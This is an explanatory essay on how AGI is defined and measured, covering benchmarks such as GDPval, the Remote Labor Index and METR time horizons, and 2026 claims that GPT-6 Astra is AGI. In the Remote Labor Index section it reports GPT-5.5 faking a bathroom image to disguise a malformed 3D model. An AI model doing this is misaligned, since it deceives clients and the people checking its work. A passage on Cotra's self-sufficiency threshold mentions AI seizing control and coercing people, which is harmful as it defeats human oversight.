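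Any such index leaves out abilities that nobody tests. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) argues that these are often the abilities models lack. Models learn mostly from what people have written and done, which rarely shows how people notice their own mistakes, abandon a failing plan or arrive at a new explanation. The paper examines 37 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published with their leading models in late 2025. Most tested planning, logic and similar skills, and the only clear exceptions were ARC-AGI-2 and a customer-service test. A language model classified the benchmarks, so the exact proportions are uncertain. ARC-AGI-3 has since added a test of how well systems adapt.

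Mineault and colleagues also asked three leading models to build a web page for practising checkmates in one move. The models wrote competent code for a board with movable pieces, but the positions were often impossible. When the researchers gave one system feedback, it kept inventing positions and never checked them with the chess software already in its program. A novice programmer might have struggled with the board but would have tried the puzzles. The researchers expect later models to get this right, but the example shows how one missing habit can spoil otherwise expert work.

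### Is a system that leads in 80% of domains close to AGI?

The answer depends partly on whether the definition covers most tasks or all of them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) requires AGI to handle most economically valuable work, not all of it. The paper contrasts this with high-level machine intelligence, a term from expert surveys that requires machines to outperform people at every task.

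Even with a fixed definition, which domains a system is weak in matters more than how many. A system that is weak only at music and drawing could have the same average score across domains as one that is weak only at remembering past work and noticing its own errors. Weakness at music would hardly affect an accountant's work, but poor memory would affect almost every job that lasts more than a day.

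The time needed to fix the weaknesses could also vary enormously. If more training data would be enough, the system might be months from matching people everywhere. If the remaining abilities require a method that nobody has discovered, its rise from 40% to 80% is a poor guide to how long the rest will take. Pessimists can point out that developers tend to solve the easier problems first, so the last 20% contains the problems that no method has solved so far. Optimists can reply that the weaknesses may share a cause. For example, a good solution to long-term memory could improve planning, learning and long projects at once.

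### How the last 20% limits a job

Suppose a consultant takes ten hours to write a report, and an AI system reduces eight of those hours to zero. The consultant still needs two hours for each report, so output per worker rises fivefold. In general, if AI eliminates a share s of the working time, output can rise by a factor of at most

1 ÷ (1 − s)

This is the same reasoning as Amdahl's law in computing, which gives the limit on how much a program can gain from speeding up only part of it.

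The fivefold figure assumes that the other two hours stay the same, that the AI's work needs no checking and that clients want five times as many reports. If checking takes a quarter of the time that the AI saved, each report takes four hours and output rises only 2.5 times. Redesigning the work can instead raise output further. If the firm halves the remaining two hours by replacing a long client meeting with a short form, output rises tenfold.

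The formula also implies that the last few tasks can matter more than all the earlier ones. Automating 80% of a worker's time multiplies output by five, and automating another 10% doubles that. At 99%, output can rise at most a hundredfold, and at 100% the worker's time no longer limits it. A quasi-AGI could therefore have modest effects for years and then much larger ones after a small improvement in its weakest ability.

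### How small errors add up

Weaknesses also limit work with many steps. If each of 20 necessary steps succeeds 95% of the time, and errors are independent and never corrected, the whole task succeeds about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). The result depends heavily on those assumptions.

| Arrangement | Chance that the whole job succeeds |
|---|---|
| 20 steps, no checking | 36% |
| 10 steps, no checking | 60% |
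| 20 steps; a check catches 80% of errors and allows one retry | 79% |
| 20 steps; a check catches every error and allows one retry | 95% |
| 20 steps; all the errors fall in the same 5% of jobs | 95% |

The two rows with retries assume that a second attempt also succeeds 95% of the time and that the check never rejects correct work. A system that repeats its mistake gains nothing from a retry. Checks are easiest when something outside the system reveals the error, such as a program crashing or accounts failing to balance. Otherwise the system has to detect its own mistakes, which the models in the chess experiment did not do.

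The last row matters for jagged systems. If a system handles most jobs perfectly and a few kinds very badly, it can succeed far more often than 36% of the time. Its users then need to identify the kinds of job it handles badly, as in Gans's model, rather than check every step of every job.

Mineault and colleagues used METR's data on software tasks to measure how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. They calculated the ratio of the task length that a model completes 80% of the time to the length it completes half the time. A lower ratio means that success falls more slowly. The ratio would be about 0.32 if the risk of failure stayed constant throughout a task. It has been about 0.2 for leading models since GPT-4, and it is 0.04 for people.

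If a worker completes tasks of a certain length 80% of the time and the risk of failure is constant, the worker would complete tasks ten times as long about 11% of the time. The curves drawn by Mineault and colleagues put the figure at about 34% for recent models and about 60% for people. Models therefore do better than a constant risk of failure predicts, presumably because they catch some of their errors. The human figure is tentative because its curve is based on two estimates on one set of tasks.

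### Which weaknesses remain?

In a July 2026 review, Margondai and colleagues find that people are still more reliable on long tasks and better at solving unfamiliar problems, knowing when they are wrong, learning from little experience and doing physical work. Much of their evidence comes from models from 2023 to 2025, and some of it is out of date. For example, they call ARC-AGI-2 one of the more durable examples of human advantage because leading systems scored below 5% on it in 2025, but GPT-6.2 has since come close to a perfect score.

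Long-term memory is harder to assess because the AGI Score's zero for memory storage is for GPT-5, not a newer model. Continual learning looks like a more definite weakness, though the evidence here is expert judgement rather than test results. Mineault and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that current models still need retraining on massive datasets to absorb new information, and Genewein and colleagues at DeepMind also list continual learning as a gap.

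More direct evidence about reliability comes from TinyFish's (2026) summary of Stanford University's 2026 AI Index. One model read analogue clocks correctly 50.1% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. The best model completed 66% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer use, compared with 72% for people. Newer models may have passed both human scores, but in November DeepMind still considered everyday reliability enough of a problem to build a benchmark for it.

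The clearest gap is in physical work. Margondai and colleagues cite the AI Index's finding that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks. This gap matters only for definitions of AGI that include physical tasks, as Gubrud's did.

### Are the gaps closing?

Most individual gaps are closing, often quickly. The best OSWorld score rose from 12% to 66% in about a year, and ARC-AGI-2 went from nearly impossible to nearly solved in less than two. Margondai and colleagues say the human advantage has been shrinking "benchmark by benchmark". The length of software tasks that the leading model can complete with a 50% success rate rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 16 hours for Claude Mythos, a 240-fold increase.

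The unevenness may be more persistent. TinyFish sees no obvious sign in the AI Index that jaggedness is shrinking. Mineault and colleagues found that the ratio between the two task lengths had hardly changed since GPT-4, even though both lengths had increased enormously. The same pattern appears in Gans's model when developers add pylons without changing their spacing.

In *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026) asked 30 versions of language models from 2025 and earlier to keep proposing ideas on 155 scientific questions until they repeated themselves or stopped making sense. Stronger models produced more ideas on average, but their results also varied more from question to question. Some of this extra variation is expected, because the count has no upper limit and a model that averages two ideas has little room to vary. Teams of different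 models outperformed any single model, so combining models can fill some gaps, though not those that all of them share.

*On Jaggedness (2026)* observes that some people judge AI by its best performance and others by its worst, so they disagree about how fast it is improving. Both groups can be right about the evidence. As a system's gaps shrink, someone who always gives it the same kind of job will find it more dependable, but someone who responds to each improvement by assigning longer and harder jobs may see it keep failing about as often as before.

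## Can paid work or task length serve as the yardstick?

Several definitions of AGI measure a system by the paid work it can do. They don't need to list the abilities behind that work, because a customer can decide whether a translation is worth paying for without a theory of intelligence. Some researchers instead measure the length of the tasks a system can finish.

### Definitions based on work

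In 2005 the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed an "employment test" to replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. A program passes the employment test if it can do the jobs people ordinarily do, and the measure of progress is the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably. Nilsson argued for general-purpose systems that could learn a job by being taught, as a new employee does, rather than a separate program for every job. Otherwise, a large enough collection of narrow programs would count as human-level AI.

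OpenAI's 2018 charter, as METR quotes it, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This sets a threshold rather than measuring a fraction, and machines must do better than people to meet it. A system that did every job slightly worse than people, but well enough for employers, would pass Nilsson's test but not the charter's. Read literally, the charter also includes work that isn't done on a computer, such as nursing, plumbing and cooking, which many later definitions leave out.

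In 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed a single difficult assignment as a test for "artificial capable intelligence", a stage before full AGI at which a system can achieve complex goals with little supervision. The system gets $100,000 and a few months to turn it into $1 million by selling products online. It has to research the market, design a product, find a manufacturer, negotiate and advertise.

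The assignment requires many skills, but the result is hard to interpret. Very few people could multiply their money by ten in a few months, so a system that failed might still be better at running a shop than most people. Success can also depend on luck, because if a product has a one in ten chance of becoming a hit on that scale, ten copies of the same mediocre system, each with its own $100,000, have about a 65% chance of producing at least one hit (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Morris and colleagues add that aiming only for profit could encourage a system to do harm.

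At the beginning of 2026, even a much easier business was too difficult for Claude Opus 4.5. Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, gave the example of running a vending machine at a profit.

### Ability and deployment

Morris and colleagues grade what a system could do, even if the law keeps it out of the workplace. Conversely, companies sometimes replace their telephone staff with a chatbot that does the job worse.

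Some definitions measure economic effects instead of ability. METR lists a profit of $100 billion and world economic growth of 10% as examples. Both depend on prices, laws and demand as well as on what the system can do. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) note that electricity, aeroplanes and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy. They prefer to test ability directly because adoption statistics would reveal it late.

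OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, finds that demand for freelance services is shifting and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and more hours. This kind of evidence about deployment shows what clients are buying, but it doesn't show which of those projects an AI system could have completed alone.

### Four ways to count "most work"

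Suppose an accounting firm employs 20 people who all work the same hours. Each of its three occupations involves ten kinds of task, and an AI system can do some of those tasks.

| Occupation | Workers | Hourly pay | Tasks the AI can do | Share of working time those tasks take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | 10 | $20 | 9 of 10 | 70% |
| Accountant | 5 | $50 | 6 of 10 | 30% |
| Partner | 5 | $150 | 3 of 10 | 10% |

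The system can do 60% of the kinds of task (18 of 30), but these account for only 45% of the firm's hours and 24% of its wage bill. It can do two out of three occupations if doing most of an occupation's tasks is enough, but none if it has to do them all. The same system in the same firm could therefore meet or fail the charter's "most", depending on which measure is used.

Another problem with counting by wages is that wages respond to automation. Once a machine does a task for almost nothing, people can no longer earn much from it, and it makes up a smaller part of "economically valuable work". *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of people who once did calculations for a living. Electronic calculators took over that job but could not do the jobs those workers moved to, as a general AI system might. The charter doesn't specify whether "most" refers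 to the work people did in 2018 or the work they do at the time of the test. If it means the latter, the standard changes as machines get closer to meeting it.

### GDPval

In 2025, OpenAI released GDPval, a test of paid work. Patwardhan and colleagues began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of the United States' economic output. In each sector, they chose the five mainly digital occupations with the highest total earnings. They counted an occupation as mainly digital if at least 60% of its tasks, weighted by importance and frequency, are done on a computer. The 44 resulting occupations, which include lawyers, nurses and film editors, together earn about $3 trillion a year.

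Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. A task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and the finished product, such as a report or a spreadsheet. A task takes an expert about seven hours on average. Other experts in the same occupation then compare the professional's product with a model's, without labels showing which is which, and choose the better one or call it a tie. Each comparison takes more than an hour. The human grading covers 220 of the tasks.

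The comparison is not perfectly blind. Patwardhan and colleagues admit that judges may have recognised models by their style, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Experts also agree with one another only 71% of the time.

In the original GDPval test, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying on 47.6% of tasks. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for Epoch AI by Brand and Burnham (2026), reports that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* later reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. The more expensive GPT-5.5 Pro scored lower than GPT-5.5, at 82.3%, so a gap of two or three points probably doesn't mean much. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its September model, doesn't include a GDPval score.

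A score of 84.9% is the share of comparisons a model won or tied, not the share of an office's work it can do. Because ties count as successes, two equally good professionals would each score more than 50% against the other. GPT-5.2 Pro's 74%, for example, consisted of 60% wins and 14% ties. At that rate of ties, equal quality would give a score of 57%. The score also doesn't reflect how serious the losses are. A loss over an ugly slide counts the same as a loss over an invented sales figure, though the invented figure is much more likely to get an employee fired.

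The tasks are also more self-contained than most jobs. The request contains everything the worker needs, and nobody has to question a client, use the company's own software or learn that a manager wanted something different. When Patwardhan and colleagues removed some of the context, the models did worse.

### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI took a different approach with the Remote Labor Index (RLI), published the same month as GDPval. Mazeika and colleagues bought samples of past work from Upwork freelancers and added projects from elsewhere. They kept 240, covering 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, including architecture, animation, music and data analysis. A typical project took its freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few large ones raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

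An AI system gets the client's brief and files and must deliver the finished product. Three judges compare that product with the freelancer's version and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

At launch the best system, an agent called Manus, automated 2.5% of the projects. Many failures were basic, such as files that would not open or an eight-second video for a client who wanted eight minutes.

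Manus's score was even lower when measured by money instead of number of projects. The projects it completed were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%. Measuring by money also reversed the order of Grok 4 and GPT-5. Grok 4 completed more projects (2.1% against 1.7%), but GPT-5's were worth more ($1,180 against $858).

Mazeika and colleagues report that their judges agreed 94.4% of the time. But nearly all the AI work failed, and two judges who each passed 2.5% of it at random would agree about 95% of the time (0.975² + 0.025²). The agreement rate therefore gives little evidence of how well the judges handled close cases, which will become more common as models improve.

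The best score has since risen more than sixfold. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. When the newsletter Import AI (2026) covered the results in July, Fable's score was 16.1%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that this figure covered only 218 of the projects, because the US government had restricted access to the model before testing finished. Even if Fable had failed all the others, it would have scored 14.6%.

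The increase since 2025 comes from both better models and a different set-up. The first systems had an hour for each project, according to Brand and Burnham, and a budget of $30, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. The 2026 systems had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable. A second AI agent also criticised each draft before submission. The new set-up is closer to how a company would use the models.

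### Why one model scores 85% and 6%

GPT-5.5 matches or beats professionals on 84.9% of GDPval tasks but only 6.3% of RLI projects. Someone might call it AGI or barely useful, depending on which of the two figures they saw.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the tasks | Professionals wrote them for the test | Mostly past freelance projects |
| Typical product | Documents, spreadsheets and slides | Designs, 3D models, video and audio |
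| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Judges' decision | Which product is better, or whether they tie | Whether a client would accept the AI's product as at least as good |
| GPT-5.5's score | 84.9% | 6.3% |

The type of product probably matters most. Language models learn mainly from text and are much better at writing a report than at building a 3D model. RLI covers so much visual and audio work partly because the judges must be able to inspect the products in a web browser, which excluded projects such as back-end programming. Visual and audio work is also harder for the agents because, as Brand and Burnham note, Photoshop and some professional design programs don't run on the Linux computers the agents used.

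There is only weak evidence that models do worse on RLI projects because the projects are longer. The Center for AI Safety found that models were no less likely to succeed on RLI projects that took people longer. Brand and Burnham also review a third test, APEX-Agents, in which systems do banking, consulting and legal work with many irrelevant files present. Its tasks take experts only about two hours, yet the best score in February 2026 was 30%, far below the best score on GDPval's seven-hour tasks. The comparison is rough because its designers deliberately made the APEX-Agents tasks hard for models, but it shows that many things besides length can make a task difficult.

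Neither score applies to work in general. GDPval is more relevant to an office that writes reports, and RLI to an animation studio. Even in those workplaces, Brand and Burnham think an AI with a perfect score would change jobs more than eliminate them. Employees would spend less time producing work and more time planning it, delegating it and checking the results, as programmers already do.

People may have to keep checking the work for some time. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it to match human verdicts on older models. The automated judge then gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, almost three times the score from human judges. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, and a judge had to open the malformed 3D model behind it to detect the fake. An AI judge that struggles with design software will miss the same faults as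 the AI worker.

A broader study of text-based work suggests that a system won't suddenly become able to do "most work". In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers, who judged AI output on over 6,000 tasks. Abilities mostly improved gradually and across many tasks at once, with little evidence of sudden jumps confined to a few kinds of task. The study only included tasks that a language model could at least attempt, so the result may not apply to the kind of work in RLI.

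### One-minute and one-month AGI

In 2023, Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed calling a system a t-AGI if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each one. A one-second AGI has to recognise objects and judge whether a sentence is grammatical. A one-minute AGI answers questions about a short passage, a one-hour AGI sits exams and gives legal opinions, and a one-day AGI writes good essays and negotiates business deals. A one-month AGI could found a company, and a one-year AGI would beat experts at almost everything.

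The time limit applies only to the people, and the machine might finish a month's work in an hour. Ngo also extends the scale to groups, defining a (t, n)-AGI as a system that beats any n people working together for time t. He thinks of superintelligence as a system that could outdo all eight billion people working for a year.

In 2023 Ngo thought the best systems were one-second AGIs, nearly one-minute AGIs, and a couple of years from one-hour AGIs. He also listed developments he thought more likely than not by the end of 2025, and tasks that the best people would still do better. Several of these predictions are specific enough to check.

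| Prediction for the end of 2025 | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI designs, codes and distributes whole apps, except the most complex | Coding agents could build and publish simple apps from a written request | Broadly right |
| AI beats anyone at any computer task that an office worker can do in ten minutes | The best system still did worse than people on OSWorld's computer tasks | Wrong |
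| AI makes coherent five-minute films | RLI agents delivered a few seconds of video when clients wanted minutes | Probably wrong |
| People are still better at following a plan for several days | Claude Opus 4.5 could not run a vending machine at a profit | Right |
| People are still better at typical manual work | Robots still failed at most household tasks | Right |

This is a reasonable record, given that Ngo claimed only to be more than 50% confident in these predictions. His predictions that AI would do better than most peer reviewers and write more effective plans than any person are harder to settle, because there is no agreed test of either.

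By the end of 2025, models were matching professionals on most of GDPval's day-long assignments but still failing at ten-minute jobs that require a mouse. One leading model couldn't reliably read an analogue clock, which takes people seconds. Ngo's definition allows for exceptions because it requires only "most" tasks, but if exceptions are as common among one-minute tasks as among one-day tasks, t isn't a very useful measure of what a system can do.

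### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon resembles t-AGI, but it comes from test results in one field. METR first times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, that range from a few seconds to more than a day's work. A model then attempts each task several times, usually with a program scoring the results. Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time the task took people. A simple way to write the curve is

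chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the human time, and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve reaches 80%.

METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, in late 2025, was a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. The model had an even chance of completing a task that takes a person most of a working day, but an employer who wanted it to succeed four times out of five could give it only tasks that take a person less than half an hour. A logistic curve through these two points has a slope, b, of about 0.58 and would put the 99% horizon at about seven seconds. That number is not believable, because it depends entirely on the assumed shape of the curve, but it shows that a 50% horizon is a poor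 guide to performance on work that has to be right nearly every time.

The estimates are also very uncertain. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In January 2026 METR added more long tasks, which raised the central estimate to 5 hours 20 minutes. In March it corrected its model of the data, which lowered recent values by up to 20%.

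METR's test is no longer hard enough to measure the latest models reliably. METR estimates a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. The 16-hour figure for Claude Mythos is only a lower bound, and METR considers measurements above that unreliable with its current tasks. If a model completes nearly all the long tasks, the fitted curve can't distinguish a horizon of 20 hours from one of 200.

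The people METR timed were skilled but new to each project, as a contractor would be. When METR tried some real tasks from its own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. A 12-hour horizon might therefore correspond to only an hour or two of work for an employee who knows the system well. METR's test tasks are also self-contained and have clear success criteria, unlike many of a programmer's usual tasks.

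### Length is not breadth

Even a perfect measurement would cover only software, which suits language models unusually well because they have a great deal of code to learn from and can check their work by running it. In 2025, METR compared several fields and found that time horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

RLI poses a more serious problem, because it may be impossible to calculate a horizon for varied work. The method assumes that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI. When the Center for AI Safety plotted AI success against the time people took, the line was flat or rose slightly. Some music transcription is quick for a professional but beyond the models, while the models can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. Without a downward slope, the curve has no meaningful point at which success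 falls to 50%.

A software horizon is still useful for tracking progress in software and for forecasting milestones in automating AI research, which is largely software work. But a system with a one-month software horizon could be unable to animate a one-minute advertisement. To support a claim of generality, testers would need horizons in many fields, plus a different measure for fields where task length doesn't predict difficulty. They would then have to decide how to combine these measures, as with any other profile of abilities.

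### AI that could maintain itself

Cotra proposes in Planned Obsolescence that people stop arguing about AGI and watch for a self-sufficient AI population. Such a population is a set of AI systems, together with their chips, robots, factories and power stations, that could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every person suddenly died.

This is a much stricter threshold than any test of office work. To avoid shutting down, the systems would have to repair the power grid and the buildings that house their chips. To grow, they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, make new chips and build new power stations. They would eventually need to invent replacements for whatever ran out. A system could match experts at every computer task and still fail because no robot could fix an electrical transformer.

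The threshold also depends on deployment, which Cotra considers an advantage. If people still ran the power stations, AI systems capable of running them might not be able to build enough robots in time to keep the electricity on. She expects such gaps to be brief because the companies that make chips and AI would race to automate their own production, probably within a couple of years of being able to. This is the least certain part of the argument, since mines and power stations take years to build, and she acknowledges that the speed of adoption is an open research problem.

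Cotra chose the threshold because she studies whether AI could take over the world. AI systems that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would also destroy themselves. She warns against treating this as a safety margin, since AI could seize control earlier and force or persuade people to keep the machines running.

Self-sufficiency works better as a warning threshold than as a scale, because a pocket calculator and GPT-6 Astra both fail it. Nobody can run the test, but a practical version would track which steps in producing chips, robots and electricity still need people. Even then, Cotra expects a period when nobody is sure whether the last few workers are replaceable. The threshold also doesn't cover abilities that machines don't need for their own survival, so a population of AI systems could maintain itself for centuries and still be worse than people at teaching a child to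 read.

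## Has human-level AI already arrived?

AI systems clearly can't yet maintain themselves without people, which is one standard for AGI, but some other standards are so lenient that language models may have met them years ago. Public claims that they had began soon after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. That month, Microsoft researchers published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, which called the model an "early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI, as Kahn (2026) recalls in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’ But no one can agree*. Many critics saw this as hype, and even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described GPT-4 as "still flawed, still limited". In September, Altman announced that "AGI has been achieved internally". He took it back a few hours later and may have been joking, as Marcus acknowledges in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*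 (2023).

### The argument from generality

Marcus was mainly replying to a more serious claim. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argue in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* that generality is the key property of AGI and that the leading models of 2023 already had it. Earlier systems did only what engineers had prepared them to do. MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, dealt only with bacterial infections, and even a system trained on several tasks could do only those tasks. Language models can discuss almost any topic, do many kinds of task and converse in dozens of languages, and some can also handle images and sound.

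The models can also follow instructions for a task that nobody trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig give the example of asking for "equiantonyms", an invented word for opposites with the same number of letters, such as "love" and "hate". They consider this ability especially important because it extends a model's range from the tasks in its training data to any task someone can describe.

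Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who argued in 2023 that AGI had already arrived, admit that the models of that year invented court cases and made mistakes in simple arithmetic. They compare these models to the ENIAC of 1945, which was a poor computer by later standards but is now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic one. The comparison only partly works, because the ENIAC could have done any calculation that a modern computer can, given enough time and memory, while a language model from 2023 could not have finished a month-long project however long it ran. The comparison holds if the model only needed more computing power, but not if it lacked a necessary ability, such as long-term memory.

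*Modern Transformers are AGI, and Human-Level* (Demski, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion from the history of the term. (Transformers are the type of neural network behind most language models.) Researchers adopted "AGI" in the early 2000s to distinguish their goal from narrow AI. Demski argues that current models are not narrow, because they have at least mediocre competence at almost everything, usually including tasks that are new to them. For about a year, he had been answering "zero" when people asked how long it would be until AGI. He thought they wanted to know when AI would become catastrophically dangerous, and that "AGI" was the wrong word for that.

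Demski also calls the models human-level, because their results usually fall within the range of human performance. He thinks people who dismiss them as stupid are comparing them with experts. One article he quotes describes a man who asked GPT-4 how to make as much money as possible from $100. Two months later, the man had a website with one comment and no sales. Many people would have done no better with $100, but the human range is a very low bar, since it includes the worst performers, such as a beginner who loses every game of chess. Morris and colleagues would class a general system at that standard as Emerging, the level they gave ChatGPT in 2023.

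The history of the term doesn't settle the question either. Goertzel and his colleagues wanted a term that contrasted with narrow AI, but Gubrud's earlier definition and Nilsson's employment test both required machines that could do people's jobs, and the models of 2024 met neither standard.

In February 2026, *Nature* published a more recent argument that human-level AI has arrived, in a comment by the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that "by reasonable standards" some artificial systems are now generally intelligent. They think this becomes obvious once people make fair comparisons and stop favouring human ways of thinking. Johnson presents their argument as an answer to the question Alan Turing raised in 1950 with the Turing test.

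One objection to judging people and machines only by their behaviour is that it treats both as black boxes, although engineers designed the machines and know their basic operating principles. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig answer part of this objection well. They distinguish prescriptive criticisms, that an AGI must work in a particular way, from empirical ones, that a certain kind of system will fail. If such a system then passes a well-designed test, the empirical criticism was wrong, and they see no reason to add a requirement about how it passed. Like Morris and colleagues, they also want to keep consciousness out of the definition, since it would not change how well a system does a task.

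However, the way a system is built affects how much a test result proves. A person who passes a law exam can usually handle related problems that were not on it but, as Agüera y Arcas and Norvig acknowledge, a model's training may have prepared it narrowly for the exam's questions.

### What Huang and Brockman claimed

In 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which supplies chips for training AI models, and Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, also said that human-level AI had arrived. Both have a large commercial interest in AI.

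| Date in 2026 | Speaker | Words | Definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Huang, on Lex Fridman's podcast | "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI." | Fridman's: an AI that can build a technology company worth $1 billion |
| 3 September | Brockman, at a press briefing on GPT-6 Astra | "For me personally, I do think we're there" | None |
| Early September | Brockman, in an interview about Astra | "we're into the AGI era now" | None |
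| 6 September | Huang, on social media | "AGI has arrived" | None |

Huang's March claim is the only one with a definition, which came from Fridman. He asked whether an AI could start a company and make it worth $1 billion within the next five to twenty years. Huang thought it already could, and pointed out that Fridman "didn't say forever", so a brief success would count. Later in the same interview, Huang put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at "zero percent". Kahn takes this as a sign that Huang knew AI fell short of human abilities.

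The two answers are compatible, though, because a company that is briefly worth $1 billion is very different from one worth more than $4 trillion. The definition is weak because luck or fashion can make a company valuable for a short time, and building such a company might not require many of the abilities that people have.

Huang's September post consisted of three words. Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived' after OpenAI unveils GPT-6*, reports that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's chips, with 400,000 more on the way. TechRadar's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang once again declares ‘AGI has arrived’* complains that he seemed to be trying to sell the next generation of chips. Huang might still be right, but his claim alone is poor evidence that AGI has arrived.

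Brockman was more careful. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies* gives the fullest account of his remarks at the briefing. He predicted that people would one day date the creation of AGI to "about this time", added, "I think it might be about this model", and called it "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He ended with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026), but left it "up to the reader to decide" whether Astra qualified (The Next Web, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, 2026).

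Before the launch, he had been vaguer still. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he called AGI "blurry" and said that either the previous model, Astra or the next one would "cross most people's AGI threshold". This is partly a prediction about public opinion, so a survey could test it. It could also come true because people had lowered their thresholds.

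Brockman could have used the definition in OpenAI's charter, or the company's other description of AGI as AI that is "generally smarter than humans". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that OpenAI did not formally claim in its launch materials to have reached AGI. According to Information Age, Altman had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" but also suggested that it was "sort of" here or at least close. He said "I don't think it matters" when asked how significant it would be to declare AGI.

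### How far Astra's results support the claim

A week after the launch, the AGI Society, which organises a research conference on the subject, compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed since 1950. It pointed out that neither Huang nor Brockman had specified a test or a standard of evidence. It also found that no test of AGI is generally accepted, so its comparison sets out the existing evidence without concluding whether Astra is AGI.

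The AGI Society gives no results for Astra on Turing's conversation test or the Lovelace test, in which a machine must create something that its designers can't explain by its design. It relies on evidence from earlier GPT models for both. Astra would probably pass both tests, but that would add little to the case for AGI. Engineers can't trace most of what a large neural network writes back to particular design choices, so the Lovelace test is much easier for such a system than for a hand-written program.

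Other proposals on the list are harder for Astra or don't suit it. The coffee test, which the AGI Society attributes to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, so a language model without a body can't take it. Nilsson's employment test covers ordinary jobs, and no single benchmark comes close to sampling them all.

Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems, and almost 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a test using unfamiliar games, with a favourable harness. Business Standard reports that it also scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests skill at building attacks on software flaws. OpenAI announced a proposed solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The AGI Society warns against crediting this to Astra, because a more capable internal model produced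 the proof and Astra only helped to formalise and check it. A company's systems can together match people at many things even if no single system does.

The results on computer work are less impressive, although OpenAI's charter emphasises this kind of ability. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer, Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took 75 minutes. Astra scored 59.3% on a test of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which involves automating multi-step workflows. An employer couldn't yet rely on Astra to complete every such workflow, but skilled workers might also fail some of the tasks, so these scores don't show whether Astra outperforms people.

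ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI despite Astra's near-perfect score on ARC Prize's own test. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 measures only one part of intelligence, the ability to adapt efficiently to new problems. He said he would be "amazed" if Astra had matched all human cognitive abilities, and was confident that people would find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do that Astra fails at".

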